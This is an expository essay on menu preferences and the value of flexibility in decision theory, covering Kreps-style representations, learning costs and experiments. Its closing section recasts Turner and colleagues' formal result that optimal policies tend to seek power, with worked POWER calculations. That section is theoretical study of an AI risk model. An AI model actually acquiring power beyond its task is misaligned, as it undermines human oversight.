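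Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a restaurant serves steak and a surprise dish, which is chicken half the time and steak otherwise. Raising the chance of chicken in the surprise dish helps a diner only when she wants chicken. If she is indifferent between raising it by 5 percentage points on rainy evenings and by 20 points on dry evenings, she must be four times as likely to want chicken when it rains as when it is dry. If another restaurant serves chicken and the same surprise dish, and she is indifferent between 15 points more steak in that dish on rainy evenings and 10 points more on dry ones, she is 10/15, or two-thirds, as likely to want steak when it rains as when it is dry.

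If p is the probability that she wants chicken in dry weather, these two comparisons give

1 − 4p = (2/3)(1 − p).

So p = 0.1, and the probability that she wants chicken when it rains is 0.4.

This would not work if the weather had nothing to do with her tastes, because both ratios would be 1 and any value of p would satisfy the equation. Sadowski's main axiom rules this out. It requires that if, in some weather, she prefers having menus x and y together to having y alone, then there is some weather in which she is not indifferent between x and y. With finitely many kinds of weather, the axiom holds exactly when the number of tastes equals the number of linearly independent probability distributions that the weather gives her over those tastes. With three possible tastes, there must therefore be at least three kinds of weather.

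The method assumes that weather doesn't change the strength of a taste, and an observer can't test this assumption from choices among plans. Sadowski proves that if the diner's ranking of plans has a formula in which both the strength and the probability of her tastes vary with the weather, it also has one in which only the probabilities vary. If rain made her want chicken more intensely but no more often, an observer would wrongly conclude that she wanted it more often. The observer could detect the mistake from her orders, because she would order chicken equally often in both kinds of weather.

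Sadowski's example is a retailer who signs a contract with a supplier before she knows tomorrow's demand. The contract lets her choose from one set of quantities if consumer confidence is high and another if it is low. Economists who study contracts often assume that the two parties agree on the probabilities of each other's future tastes. Sadowski's result shows how that assumption could be tied to choices among contracts.

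### Probabilities from saving

Krishna and Sadowski (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, use a person's willingness to trade the present for the future. Each item on today's menu is now a pair (c, y), where c is what she consumes today and y is the menu she will face tomorrow. An expensive dinner leaves her with less money, and so a smaller menu, for the next day. Krishna and Sadowski began in a 2012 working paper with the case in which she draws a new taste each day, with the same probabilities every time. The value of a menu is then

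V(x) = Σ π(s) max [U(c, s) + δV(y)], where the sum runs over tastes s and the maximum over pairs (c, y) in x.

The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the future. The formula is recursive, with V on both sides, because she values tomorrow's menu the same way as today's, taking into account the choices she will make then and the menus those choices will leave for later.

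Her mood today affects the utility of dinner but not the value of tomorrow's menu, so we can use tomorrow's menu in place of money. Suppose that adding chicken to a steak menu raises its value by 0.1 when both dishes leave her the same menu for tomorrow, but by only 0.08 when ordering chicken lowers the discounted value of tomorrow's menu by 0.1. She loses that 0.1 only when she orders chicken, so she must expect to order it with probability 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2, and to prefer it by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 on average when she does. We can find δ by comparing an improvement to a fixed meal today with the same improvement tomorrow.

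This calculation would fail if today's mood helped to predict tomorrow's, because a diner who wants chicken tonight might then value chicken more highly tomorrow too. The 2014 model allows tastes to persist through an observable state, such as the season, whose next value depends only on its present one. Within a season, today's taste still does not help to predict tomorrow's. In *Randomly evolving tastes and delayed commitment* (2021), Krishna and Sadowski drop the observable state and let the probabilities of tomorrow's tastes depend only on today's tastes. They still identify the probabilities and the discount factor uniquely.

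Unique probabilities make it possible to compare how much two people value flexibility. Dekel and colleagues' comparison ignored how likely each taste was. In Krishna and Sadowski's model, someone with a greater preference for flexibility has more widely spread beliefs about her future utilities. Their 2010 version gives an example economy where this makes asset prices more volatile.

*Dynamic Random Utility* (2019) shows that data on repeated choices can reveal whether someone's tastes persist or whether she is gradually learning what they are, which choices in a single period can't show. The paper also finds that a model of random tastes common in empirical work can imply that people would rather have fewer options, which can bias estimates based on it.

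### Paying for flexibility in an experiment

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) tested Ahn and Sarver's axioms on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a "High" contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a "Flex" contract offered both targets. Each contract is a menu that includes doing nothing for no pay, and Flex is the union of the other two.

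Each worker completed one session under each contract, in random order. She then repeatedly chose between contracts, with small side payments attached, and the experimenters carried out one of these choices in a final session. Dean and McNeill counted a preference as strict if she gave up at least a cent to have one contract instead of another. They recruited 239 workers and dropped 115 who made careless choices, such as refusing a side payment larger than anything the contracts could pay.

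| Ranking of the contracts | Workers | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Flex strictly better than both Low and High | 43 | 35% |
| Flex only as good as the better of the two | 40 | 32% |
| No strict preferences | 23 | 19% |
| Low or High strictly better than Flex | 7 | 6% |
| Intransitive | 11 | 9% |

Dean and McNeill report that 94% of the workers obeyed menu monotonicity, counting only the seven in the fourth row as violations. A stricter count would also exclude the 11 with intransitive preferences, leaving 106 workers, or 85%, whose rankings fit expected best choice. If workers had ranked the contracts at random, between 6% and 17% would have strictly preferred Flex to both alternatives, depending on how we model random answers. The actual figure was 35%, and it would have been 43% without the exclusions. When the experimenters also offered versions with a low target of 15, 10 or 5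 sums, 48% of the 124 workers preferred Flex to both alternatives in at least one version.

Workers who were willing to pay for an option were more likely to have used it. Among the 67 who strictly preferred Flex to High, and so placed some value on the low target, 37% did 20 sums in their Flex session, compared with 9% of the others. Among the 71 who strictly preferred Flex to Low, 77% did 50 sums, compared with 42% of the others. Of those who did 20 sums under Flex, 83% strictly preferred it to High, and of those who did 50, 71% strictly preferred it to Low. These last two figures rise to 96% and 83% without the workers who were indifferent among all the contracts.

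We can't tell from this how many people pay for options they never use. Of the workers who valued the low target, 63% had not used it, but each had only one session under Flex before choosing between contracts. Someone who wants an easy target one day in three will leave it unused on most days. Because the session came first, Dean and McNeill compared the value of an option with its earlier use, and workers might have paid for a target because they had just used it.

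Fixed differences between workers could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who always wants to do exactly 20 sums will prefer Flex to High and will use the low target, even if she is certain of her tastes. The 43 workers who strictly preferred Flex to both alternatives are better evidence. Under Flex, 12 of them did 20 sums, 28 did 50 and three did neither. We would expect this if their tastes varied, but the experiment doesn't show that any one of them would choose differently on another day.

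The workers might instead have wanted the low target in case they ran out of time. Dean and McNeill think this is unlikely, because only 17% of workers who had been too slow to finish 50 sums in at least one session preferred Flex to both alternatives, compared with 39% of the rest.

In a separate treatment, 61 of 149 workers passed the same kind of screening. The high target was 30 sums, 70 sums, or one of the two with equal chances. In the random version, workers learned the target after choosing a contract but before starting work. The rate of strict preference for flexibility was 41% in this version, compared with 23% when the target was certain to be 30 and 16% when it was certain to be 70. Uncertainty can therefore cause people to value flexibility, although the uncertainty here was about the job, not their own tastes.

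### Other reasons to want more options, or fewer

Other experiments have found that people dislike extra options. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) asked subjects to value menus of different sizes and contents. On average, subjects valued a menu at significantly less than its best item alone, and adding a worse option lowered its value. Both findings contradict menu monotonicity. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people may fear making a bad choice later, or may judge a menu as a whole instead of by its best item. If someone values a menu by something like the average of its items, adding a worse item lowers the menu's value. Dean and McNeill's workers had less reason to fear a bad choice, since they had already tried every contract and Flex had only two paid targets. The effort of thinking through more options could also make a longer menu worse.

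Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that subjects' attitudes to choice differed from one menu to another according to how they felt about the items. A label such as "flexibility-seeking" or "choice-averse" may therefore not fit a person across all menus.

People may also value options that they don't expect to use. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in several countries about whether they value freedom of choice only because it might lead to a better outcome. The paper reports that an overwhelming majority also valued it for its own sake, and that most judged how much freedom a menu offered by its size. Someone like this can violate Ahn and Sarver's first axiom by paying to have chicken on the menu and never ordering it, even if she made no mistake about her tastes.

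How often a diner orders a dish may also differ from the probability that they prefer it. In Ahn and Sarver's model, the chance that the diner prefers steak to an unfamiliar dish doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. But *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences* reports an experiment in which subjects preferred familiar options more often when the menu was larger. An observer would then infer different tastes from orders off a long menu than from orders off a short one.

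Some people also vary their choices when their tastes have had no time to change. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, gave subjects the same question twenty times at once. A sizable fraction mixed their answers in every type of problem, even when one option gave better chances of a high payoff and was never worse. An observer using Ahn and Sarver's method would take the inferior choices as evidence of an occasional taste for less money. If the same subjects saw no value in having the inferior option on the menu, the observer would conclude that they had failed to foresee this taste.

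*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) compares three explanations for such behavior: people may like mixing for its own sake, make random errors, or be uncertain about what they prefer. Less than 15% of the observations in its experiment were consistent with preferences that would make people want to mix. That leaves random error and uncertain preferences. An observer can infer the probabilities of tastes from the frequencies of orders only to the extent that uncertain preferences cause the behavior.

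## What changes when the chooser must learn or think first?

So far, the diner's mood has varied, and she has known it by the time she ordered. Suppose instead that her taste never changes, but she doesn't know whether that day's delivery brought good steak or good chicken, which are equally likely. Steak and chicken each give her utility 1 if good and 0 otherwise, and pasta gives her 0.75 either way. She may learn something about the delivery before she orders.

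Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, model this kind of choice. Each option f is an act, which pays f(ω) in state of the world ω. The observer knows the possible states of the world but not what the diner expects to find out about them. A subjective state is now a belief p that she might hold when she orders, and a menu is worth

v(x) = Σ π(p) max Σ p(ω) f(ω), where the first sum runs over beliefs p, the maximum over acts f in x, and the second sum over states ω.

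This is still an expected best choice, with beliefs in place of tastes. π(p) is the probability that the chooser will hold belief p, and we call these probabilities her *signal*. The beliefs, weighted by π, must average to her initial belief.

Suppose a waiter recommends either the steak or the chicken.

| Menu | No advice | Waiter right 80% of the time | Waiter always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| {pasta} | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
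| {steak, pasta} | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.875 |
| {steak, chicken} | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| {steak, chicken, pasta} | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |

With {steak, pasta} and the waiter who is right 80% of the time, she orders steak when he recommends it, for an expected value of 0.8, and pasta otherwise. Her overall expected value is 0.775. A waiter who is right only 70% of the time would not raise the value of the full menu, because she would order the pasta whatever he said.

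An observer can use her ranking to infer what information she expects. If she prefers the full menu to {pasta}, she thinks she may get useful advice. If she prefers it to {steak, chicken}, she thinks she may have to order without any. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this method to look for insider trading. An employee must hold restricted stock for a time, but she can either hold unrestricted stock or sell it at the market price. If she expects to learn only what the public already knows, the right to sell adds nothing. Surprise public news could also make that right valuable, so the regulator would look for an employee who values it more than the market does.

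### Reading beliefs off the ranking

We can now identify probabilities from the ranking of menus. We can no longer halve the probability of a subjective state and double the utilities in it, because the probabilities within each belief must add up to 1. Identifying the probabilities requires assuming that a payoff is worth the same in every state, which is reasonable when the diner's taste is fixed.

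For example, we can offer her a menu of steak and a sure payoff c. As c rises, the menu's value rises at a rate equal to the probability that she will take the sure payoff. With the 80% waiter, the rate is 0 while c is below 0.2, 1/2 while c is between 0.2 and 0.8, and 1 above that. She therefore expects to put the probability that the steak is good at either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances of each.

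Dillenberger and colleagues use most of the axioms for menus of lotteries, including independence and menu monotonicity. They also assume that an act adds no value to a menu if another act on the menu is at least as good in every state.

They also compare people's preference for flexibility. Ann has more of it than Beth if, whenever Beth finds a menu at least as good as a single act, Ann does too. This holds exactly when Ann expects to be better informed in David Blackwell's sense, which means that Beth would do at least as well with Ann's signal as with her own, whatever the menu. But Ann won't necessarily gain more than Beth from every extra option. In the table, a diner whose waiter is always right gains 0.125 when a restaurant with steak and pasta adds chicken, and nothing when one with steak and chicken adds pasta. A diner without advice gains nothing in the first case and 0.25 in the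 second.

### When learning has a cost

Suppose there is no waiter, but the diner can give up 0.2 in utility to find out exactly what arrived. After she sees the menu, she decides whether to find out.

| Menu | Value without learning | Value with learning, minus 0.2 | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| {pasta} | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| {steak, pasta} | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| {chicken, pasta} | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
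| {steak, chicken, pasta} | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Chicken adds nothing to {pasta} but adds 0.05 to {steak, pasta}. This violates ordinal submodularity, so by Kreps's theorem no collection of tastes can produce her ranking. Learning is worth the 0.2 only when both steak and chicken are available, so the best signal depends on the menu, and no single signal can produce her ranking either.

De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, give the general formula:

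v(x) = max over signals π of [b(x, π) − c(π)].

Here b(x, π) is the expected best choice from x with signal π, and c(π) is the cost of that signal. If menu y contains every item of x, then y is still at least as good as x.

1. For any fixed signal, b(y, π) ≥ b(x, π), by the original two-line proof.
2. The signal costs the same with either menu, so subtracting c(π) preserves the inequality.
3. This holds for every signal, so the best result she can get with y is at least as good as the best she can get with x.

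Ergin and Sarver, who study the effort of working out one's own tastes, argue that a longer menu need not make her think too much, because she can ignore the added options and think exactly as she would have with the shorter menu. They assume that reading the menu takes no effort. If having to read each dish reduced a menu's value by 0.01, adding chicken to {pasta} would lower its value from 0.74 to 0.73.

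Costly thinking also breaks the independence axiom. In one of their examples, a coin toss sends someone to either a seafood restaurant with tuna and salmon or a steakhouse with filet mignon and ribeye. She has time to think about only one menu. Suppose that at each restaurant one dish is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and without thinking she can't tell which. If the coin lands first, she thinks about the restaurant she is going to and gets 1. If she has to choose a dish for each outcome in advance, she must guess at one restaurant, so she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. She therefore prefers the coin to land first, whereas the defense of independence assumed that she wouldn't care when it landed.

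De Oliveira and colleagues therefore replace independence with *aversion to contingent planning*: if two menus are equally good, neither is worse than a mixture of them. They also require that when two menus are each mixed with the same single act, changing that act doesn't change how the mixtures rank. If the diner is always indifferent to contingent planning, the model reduces to one fixed signal. Aversion may be too strong an assumption when the cost can't simply be subtracted from the benefit. *Costly subjective learning* (2025) finds that the diner may then not want the coin to land early.

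An observer can measure the cost of a signal without seeing the diner learn anything. The diner could always have used signal π, so v(x) ≥ b(x, π) − c(π). Rearranging gives c(π) ≥ b(x, π) − v(x), so each menu gives a lower bound on the cost. For exact information, {steak, pasta} gives 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125, and the full menu gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is the true cost. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the highest bound over all menus gives the only cost function with three standard properties: learning nothing costs nothing, a more informative signal never costs less, and randomizing between two signals costs no more than the average of their costs.

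### An act that replaces the menu

Economists often assume that the cost of a signal is an average over the beliefs it can produce:

c(π) = Σ π(p) ψ(p),

where ψ(p) is the cost assigned to belief p. De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, characterize such costs with two axioms.

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if x, y and the menu of items they share are all equally good, then the union of x and y is equally good too.
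- *Ignorance equivalence*: for every menu x, there is an act h such that h alone, x, and x with h added are all equally good.

Someone who chooses her information as in the general formula satisfies both axioms exactly when her costs have this form and ψ is smooth enough. With two states, "smooth enough" means that ψ has no kink at her initial belief.

The diner who can pay 0.2 for exact information violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Both {steak, pasta} and {chicken, pasta} are as good as {pasta}, but their union is better. If p is her probability that the steak is good, the cost function ψ(p) = 0.4 × |p − 1/2| gives every menu the same value as the fixed charge does. Because ψ has a kink at 1/2, even a slight change in belief from 1/2 has a cost proportional to its size, so she learns nothing unless she has enough to gain.

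Suppose the cost is instead ψ(p) = 0.8 × (p − 1/2)². Exact information still costs 0.2, but small changes in belief now have a cost close to zero. Adding steak to {pasta} is now worth about 0.003. About 11% of the time, her best signal makes her certain that the steak is good. Otherwise, it lowers her probability that the steak is good from 50% to 44%.

With a smooth ψ, two additions that are each useless can't become useful together. Kreps's stronger condition still fails, because a useless addition can become useful once a useful one is also added. For example, a lesser chicken dish worth 0.92 when the chicken is good and 0 otherwise adds nothing to {pasta} but adds a little to {steak, pasta}.

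The act h in the other axiom is worth as much as the menu and requires no learning. For the full menu with the fixed charge, h is a dish worth 0.8 whatever the kitchen received. Adding that dish to the menu would not make the diner better off, since learning already gives her 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The act h can't always be a sure payoff. With the smooth cost, {steak, pasta} is worth about 0.753, but adding a dish worth 0.753 in both states would improve the menu because that dish is better than pasta. Here h is worth about 0.80 if the steak is good and 0.71 if it isn't. Once we know h, we can ignore any new dish that is no better than h in either state, because adding it can't raise the menu's value.

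Ignorance equivalence fails if learning with probability 1/2 costs less than half as much as learning for certain. The diner could then learn half the time, take h otherwise, and do better than with x or h alone.

### When unchosen options count against her

The diner can avoid the cost of thinking about an option by ignoring it. She can't do this if someone will later ask why she didn't choose it. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, the model behind the physician who preferred fewer treatments, a menu is worth

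v(x) = I(x) − K × [H(x) − I(x)].

I(x) is the expected best choice with the information she will have. H(x) is the hindsight value, which is what she would get on average if she knew the state before choosing. K is at least 0 and measures how much she minds the shortfall, whether because of her own regret or someone else's criticism. Adding an option makes the menu no worse exactly when

increase in I ≥ K/(1 + K) × increase in H.

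Suppose the diner's waiter is right 70% of the time. If a restaurant with steak and pasta adds chicken, she will still order pasta, so I stays at 0.75. But H rises from 0.875 to 1, since chicken will sometimes turn out to have been the best choice. Adding chicken therefore makes her worse off by 0.125 × K, even though she will never order it.

If a restaurant that serves steak and chicken adds pasta, *I* rises from 0.7 to 0.75. *H* stays at 1, because in each state either steak or chicken is better than pasta. The chooser gains 0.05 × (1 + *K*), so the more she minds the shortfall between *I* and *H*, the more she gains from the pasta.

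The paper's main axiom, *conservatism*, covers additions like the pasta. If in every state some item already on the menu, not necessarily the same one each time, is at least as good as the new option, adding the option never hurts. Such an addition leaves H unchanged and can't lower I, so the inequality above always holds. In the paper's theorem, this axiom replaces menu monotonicity.

The penalty doesn't affect what she orders, because H(x) is the same whichever item she chooses. It doesn't always show in her ranking of menus either. Suppose she will learn the state exactly with probability 1/2 and otherwise learn nothing, and K is 1/2. If N(x) is the menu's value without learning, then I = 0.5H + 0.5N, and

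v = 1.5I − 0.5H = 0.25H + 0.75N.

She ranks menus exactly like someone who feels no penalty and expects to learn the state with probability 1/4, so her ranking satisfies menu monotonicity. An observer who also sees what she orders can find out that she learns the state half the time, and then work out that K is 1/2.

### What menu monotonicity requires

If menu y contains every item of menu x, two assumptions are enough to show that y is at least as good as x. The argument doesn't require free information or a sum over fixed tastes.

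- **Unchosen options cost nothing.** She can learn and choose with y exactly as she would have with x, and the result is worth the same.
- **The later choice is optimal by the standard used to value the menu.** What she actually does with y is worth at least as much, by that standard, as anything else she could do with it, including what she would have done with x.

Together these assumptions imply v(y) ≥ v(x), so if a ranking violates menu monotonicity, at least one of them has failed. A ranking can still be monotone when one fails, as with the diner whose K is 1/2. A charge for reading each dish or a penalty in hindsight violates the assumption about unchosen options, and giving in to temptation violates the one about the later choice.

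That assumption can also fail when one person picks the menu and another chooses from it, even if they have the same tastes. Suppose the diner believes that her waiter is right 80% of the time, but the friend who is reserving the table knows that he is right only 60% of the time. The diner values the full menu at 0.8 and {pasta} at 0.75. The friend expects the diner to follow the waiter's advice, so the friend values the full menu at only 0.6 and prefers the restaurant that serves only pasta.

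## Is average optimal value a menu ranking of this kind?

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in final form in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues measure how much power an artificial agent has without assuming what it will use that power for. They start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work out how well the agent could do under each possible goal, then average the results. This average is an expected best choice, with goals in place of tastes and courses of action in place of dishes on a menu.

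### Courses of action as menu items

A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R assigns each state s a number R(s), which the agent receives at every step it spends in s. (From here on, s denotes a state of the environment, not a taste.) A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A *policy* picks one action for each state.

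Suppose a robot starts in room A, and at each step it can stay where it is or go to the other room, B. Turner and colleagues include a pair of states like this in a larger example. A policy gives the robot an action for each room, so there are four policies. The two that keep it in A produce the same behavior, because it never reaches B, so the robot has three distinct courses of action. With γ = 1/2, the total discounted visits to each room are as follows.

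| Course of action | Visits to A | Visits to B | Value if A pays 0.2 and B pays 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go back and forth | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0.8 |

The two visit counts in each row form a *visit distribution*. To find the value of a policy, we multiply the visits to each state by the reward there and add up the products. The *optimal value* of a state, V*(s, R), is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under the reward function R. For the robot in the table, it is 1.

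The *average optimal value* of a state is the average of V*(s, R) over a distribution of reward functions:

average optimal value of s = E[max Σ f(t) R(t)].

Here the maximum runs over the visit distributions f available from s, the sum runs over states t, and E averages over reward functions. Suppose the rewards of the two rooms are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robot receives A's reward once, whatever it does. Its later visits count for 1 in total, and it does best to spend them all in the better room. Its average optimal value is therefore 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6.

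### The correspondence

Each part of the formula for expected best choice has a counterpart here.

| Choosing from a menu | Acting in an environment |
|---|---|
| Menu item | Visit distribution |
| Menu | All the visit distributions available from a state |
| Possible taste | Reward function |
| Probabilities of the tastes | Distribution over reward functions |
| Utility of an item under a taste | Value of a policy under a reward function |
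| Expected best choice | Average optimal value |

The items can also be written as lotteries over states, the form that Dekel and colleagues needed for their uniqueness theorem. The discounted visits always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ gives probabilities that add up to 1. For the robot, going to B and staying there becomes an even chance of A and B, and going back and forth becomes a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. If we imagine that the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the lottery gives the chance that the robot is in each room when it stops.

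Under a given reward function, a policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ is the average reward in its lottery. Rewards therefore act as utilities of outcomes, and every reward function is an expected-utility taste. Average optimal value multiplied by 1 − γ is exactly the additive expected-utility formula, with an integral replacing the sum if there are infinitely many reward functions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, and names Turner and colleagues' work as the closest precedent.

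Several facts about menus of lotteries therefore hold for environments without further proof. An agent gains nothing from being able to toss a coin between policies. Adding a visit distribution to a set of options never raises the average optimal value by more than adding it to a subset would. Finally, we can't use the average to distinguish how likely a goal is from how large its rewards are.

### Policies that are never needed

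Going back and forth is never the robot's only best option. If A gives more reward, the robot should stay in A, and if B gives more, it should go to B and stay there. If both rooms give the same reward, all three options tie. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if some reward function makes it strictly better than every other distribution available from the same state. They prove that removing all the dominated distributions leaves the optimal value unchanged under every reward function.

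This is close to Kreps's notion of domination, in which one menu dominates another if adding the second to the first brings no gain. The robot's other two options, staying in A and moving to B for good, together dominate going back and forth. Neither does so alone, because going back and forth is better than staying in A when B gives more reward, and better than moving to B for good when A gives more. Likewise, steak and chicken together dominate fish on the diner's menu, but neither does so alone.

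Kreps defines domination from a person's ranking of menus, so it depends on which tastes she might have. Turner and colleagues define it using every conceivable reward function, including those to which the distribution gives no probability. Suppose we average only over goals that favor room A. Adding the option of moving to B then doesn't raise the average, so the menu with only "stay in A" dominates moving to B in Kreps's sense. Moving to B is still non-dominated in Turner and colleagues' sense, because some goal outside the distribution would make it best.

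The two ideas agree if the distribution is broad enough. Turner and colleagues show that it is broad enough if the rewards of all the states can vary independently within some interval. Each non-dominated visit distribution is then strictly best with positive probability, so removing it would lower the average. Geometrically, adding every lottery over the items on the menu produces a shape whose corners are the non-dominated items. The proof of Kreps's theorem enlarged a menu until it held everything redundant. With a broad distribution, that enlargement produces the whole shape, and removing every dominated item leaves only the corners.

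The agent's patience doesn't affect which items are corners. For any reward function and discount rate, Turner and colleagues construct another reward function that makes the same policies optimal at a different rate. A visit distribution that is non-dominated at one rate between 0 and 1 is therefore non-dominated at all of them. Turner and colleagues contrast their definition with a looser one by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, which requires only that an item be optimal for some reward function in a given set. Going back and forth would meet the looser definition if the set included a goal that values both rooms equally.

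Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, applies the same geometry to an agent that must limit its first actions before it learns its goal. In one example, a dispatcher reserves loading bays before learning how much weight to put on each of two criteria, but can still plan the rest of the route afterward.

| Bay | Scores it can lead to |
|---|---|
| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
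| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The possible scores form a square, and (1, 2) lies on one of its edges. Bays a and b together reach all four corners, and so do c and d, so the dispatcher loses nothing by reserving only one of these pairs. Yang proves that a set of first actions preserves the best result for every choice of weights exactly when every corner can still be reached. If the dispatcher reserves only bay a, two corners can't be reached. With weights between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 1, when the first criterion has weight −1 and the second has weight 1. The best score overall is then (0, 2), worth 2, while the best score available from bay a is (1, 2), worth 1.

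### Leaving out the present reward

Turner and colleagues see two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A robot that can only stay in A has an average optimal value of 1 when γ is 1/2 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although it has no choices in either case.

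They therefore subtract the present reward and rescale:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)].

Without the first visit to s, the discounted visits add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front rescales them to sum to 1, so they form a lottery again. POWER is therefore also an expected best choice, from a menu of lotteries over the states the agent will visit from the next step onward.

The table compares three versions of the robot's environment, again with γ = 1/2 and independent, uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues calculate the same three cases for a general discount rate.

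| What the robot can do from A | Lotteries from the next step onward | Average optimal value | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stay | A for certain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Stay, or go to B, which always leads back to A | A for certain; or A with probability 1/3 and B with 2/3 | 10/9 | 11/18 |
| Stay, or go to B and then stay or return | The two above; or B for certain | 7/6 | 2/3 |

In the second row, the robot can't make full use of a high reward in B because it can be in B only every other step. In the third row, it can make full use of that reward, and its POWER is the expected value of the larger of two independent rewards.

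The most POWER a state can have is the expected reward of the best state in the environment. Turner and colleagues show that a state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state with certainty in one step and then stay there. The menu then offers every outcome with certainty. With nine rooms and independent, uniform rewards, the limit is 9/10, the value of a menu with nine independent options.

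### Why more next steps can't mean less POWER

We can rewrite POWER so that only the next step matters.

1. The optimal value of s is its present reward plus the discounted value of the best next step: V*(s, R) = R(s) + γ × max E[V*(t, R)]. The maximum runs over actions, and this E averages over the next state t that an action might lead to.
2. Subtracting R(s) and dividing by γ leaves max E[V*(t, R)].
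3. Multiplying by 1 − γ and averaging over reward functions gives

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × E[max over actions of the expected optimal value of the next state].

Suppose that state s offers every next step that state s′ offers, meaning that for each action at s′ there is an action at s with the same probabilities for the next state. Under any given reward function, the best next step from s is then at least as good as the best next step from s′, because the agent could take the same one. Averaging over reward functions preserves this inequality, so POWER(s) ≥ POWER(s′).

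This is the two-line proof of menu monotonicity again. The result holds for every bounded distribution of rewards, including one in which the rewards of different states are related. It also holds if s can match some next steps of s′ only by mixing its own actions. For example, if an action at s′ leads to t₁ or t₂ with equal chances, and s has one action for each, then the better of those two actions is at least as good as the gamble. Turner and colleagues also compare states whose options match only after we relabel the outcomes, which requires a weaker conclusion.

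States can also have similar POWER because the agent can move between them quickly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can go from either state to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With a discount rate of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

### More options and a lower average

A state can have a lower average optimal value than another even if it offers all the same next steps and more. Suppose s′ leads only to t₁, while at s the agent can choose t₁ or t₂. Both t₁ and t₂ are terminal, so the agent stays in whichever it reaches. Their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but every reward function in the distribution gives 1 to s′ and 0 to s. With γ = 1/2, the discounted rewards from the next step onward add up to the terminal state's reward. The average optimal value is therefore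 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 at s′ and 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 at s.

| | s′ | s |
|---|---|---|
| Possible next states | t₁ | t₁ or t₂ |
| Present reward | 1 | 0 |
| Average value of what follows | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Average optimal value | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The state s offers every option for the next step that s′ offers, and more, but its average optimal value is less than half that of s′. This doesn't contradict menu monotonicity, because the menu of s does not contain the menu of s′. Every visit distribution from s′ includes a visit to s′, and no visit distribution on the menu of s does. Similarly, suppose one restaurant serves an appetizer the diner loves and then steak, while another serves an appetizer she doesn't enjoy and then steak or chicken. The second offers more main courses, but neither restaurant offers all the full meals that the other does.

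Rearranging the definition of POWER shows when the two measures can disagree:

average optimal value of s = E[R(s)] + (γ/(1 − γ)) × POWER(s).

If every state has the same average reward, the first term is the same everywhere and both measures rank states in the same order. This is why average optimal value gave sensible results for the robot. When average rewards differ, a more patient agent gives relatively less weight to the average reward of the current state. In the example, s has a higher average optimal value than s′ once γ is above 6/7. At γ = 0.9, the values are 6 for s and 5.5 for s′.

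### Who is uncertain about the goal?

Kreps, like Dekel and colleagues, starts from a person's ranking of menus and derives the possible tastes from it. Turner and colleagues go in the other direction, choosing a distribution of reward functions and deriving the values of states from it. They don't need a representation theorem, because they begin with the formula that such a theorem would deliver. The distribution would also be hard to recover from their ranking of states, because the uniqueness theorem uses comparisons among all menus of lotteries, and an environment with ten states supplies only ten menus.

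The uncertainty may also belong to the observer who calculates an artificial agent's POWER, while the agent knows its reward function. Such an agent values each state by V*(s, R), without averaging over reward functions, so it resembles the diner who is certain of her taste.

Such an agent may even prefer the state with less POWER. Suppose it can go to either s or s′ in the example, with γ = 1/2. Going to s′ gives it 1 plus the reward of t₁, for a total of at least 1. Going to s gives it the larger of the two terminal rewards, which is at most 1. So s′ is at least as good as s under every goal in the distribution, although s has more POWER. Turner and colleagues also prove by example that an action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

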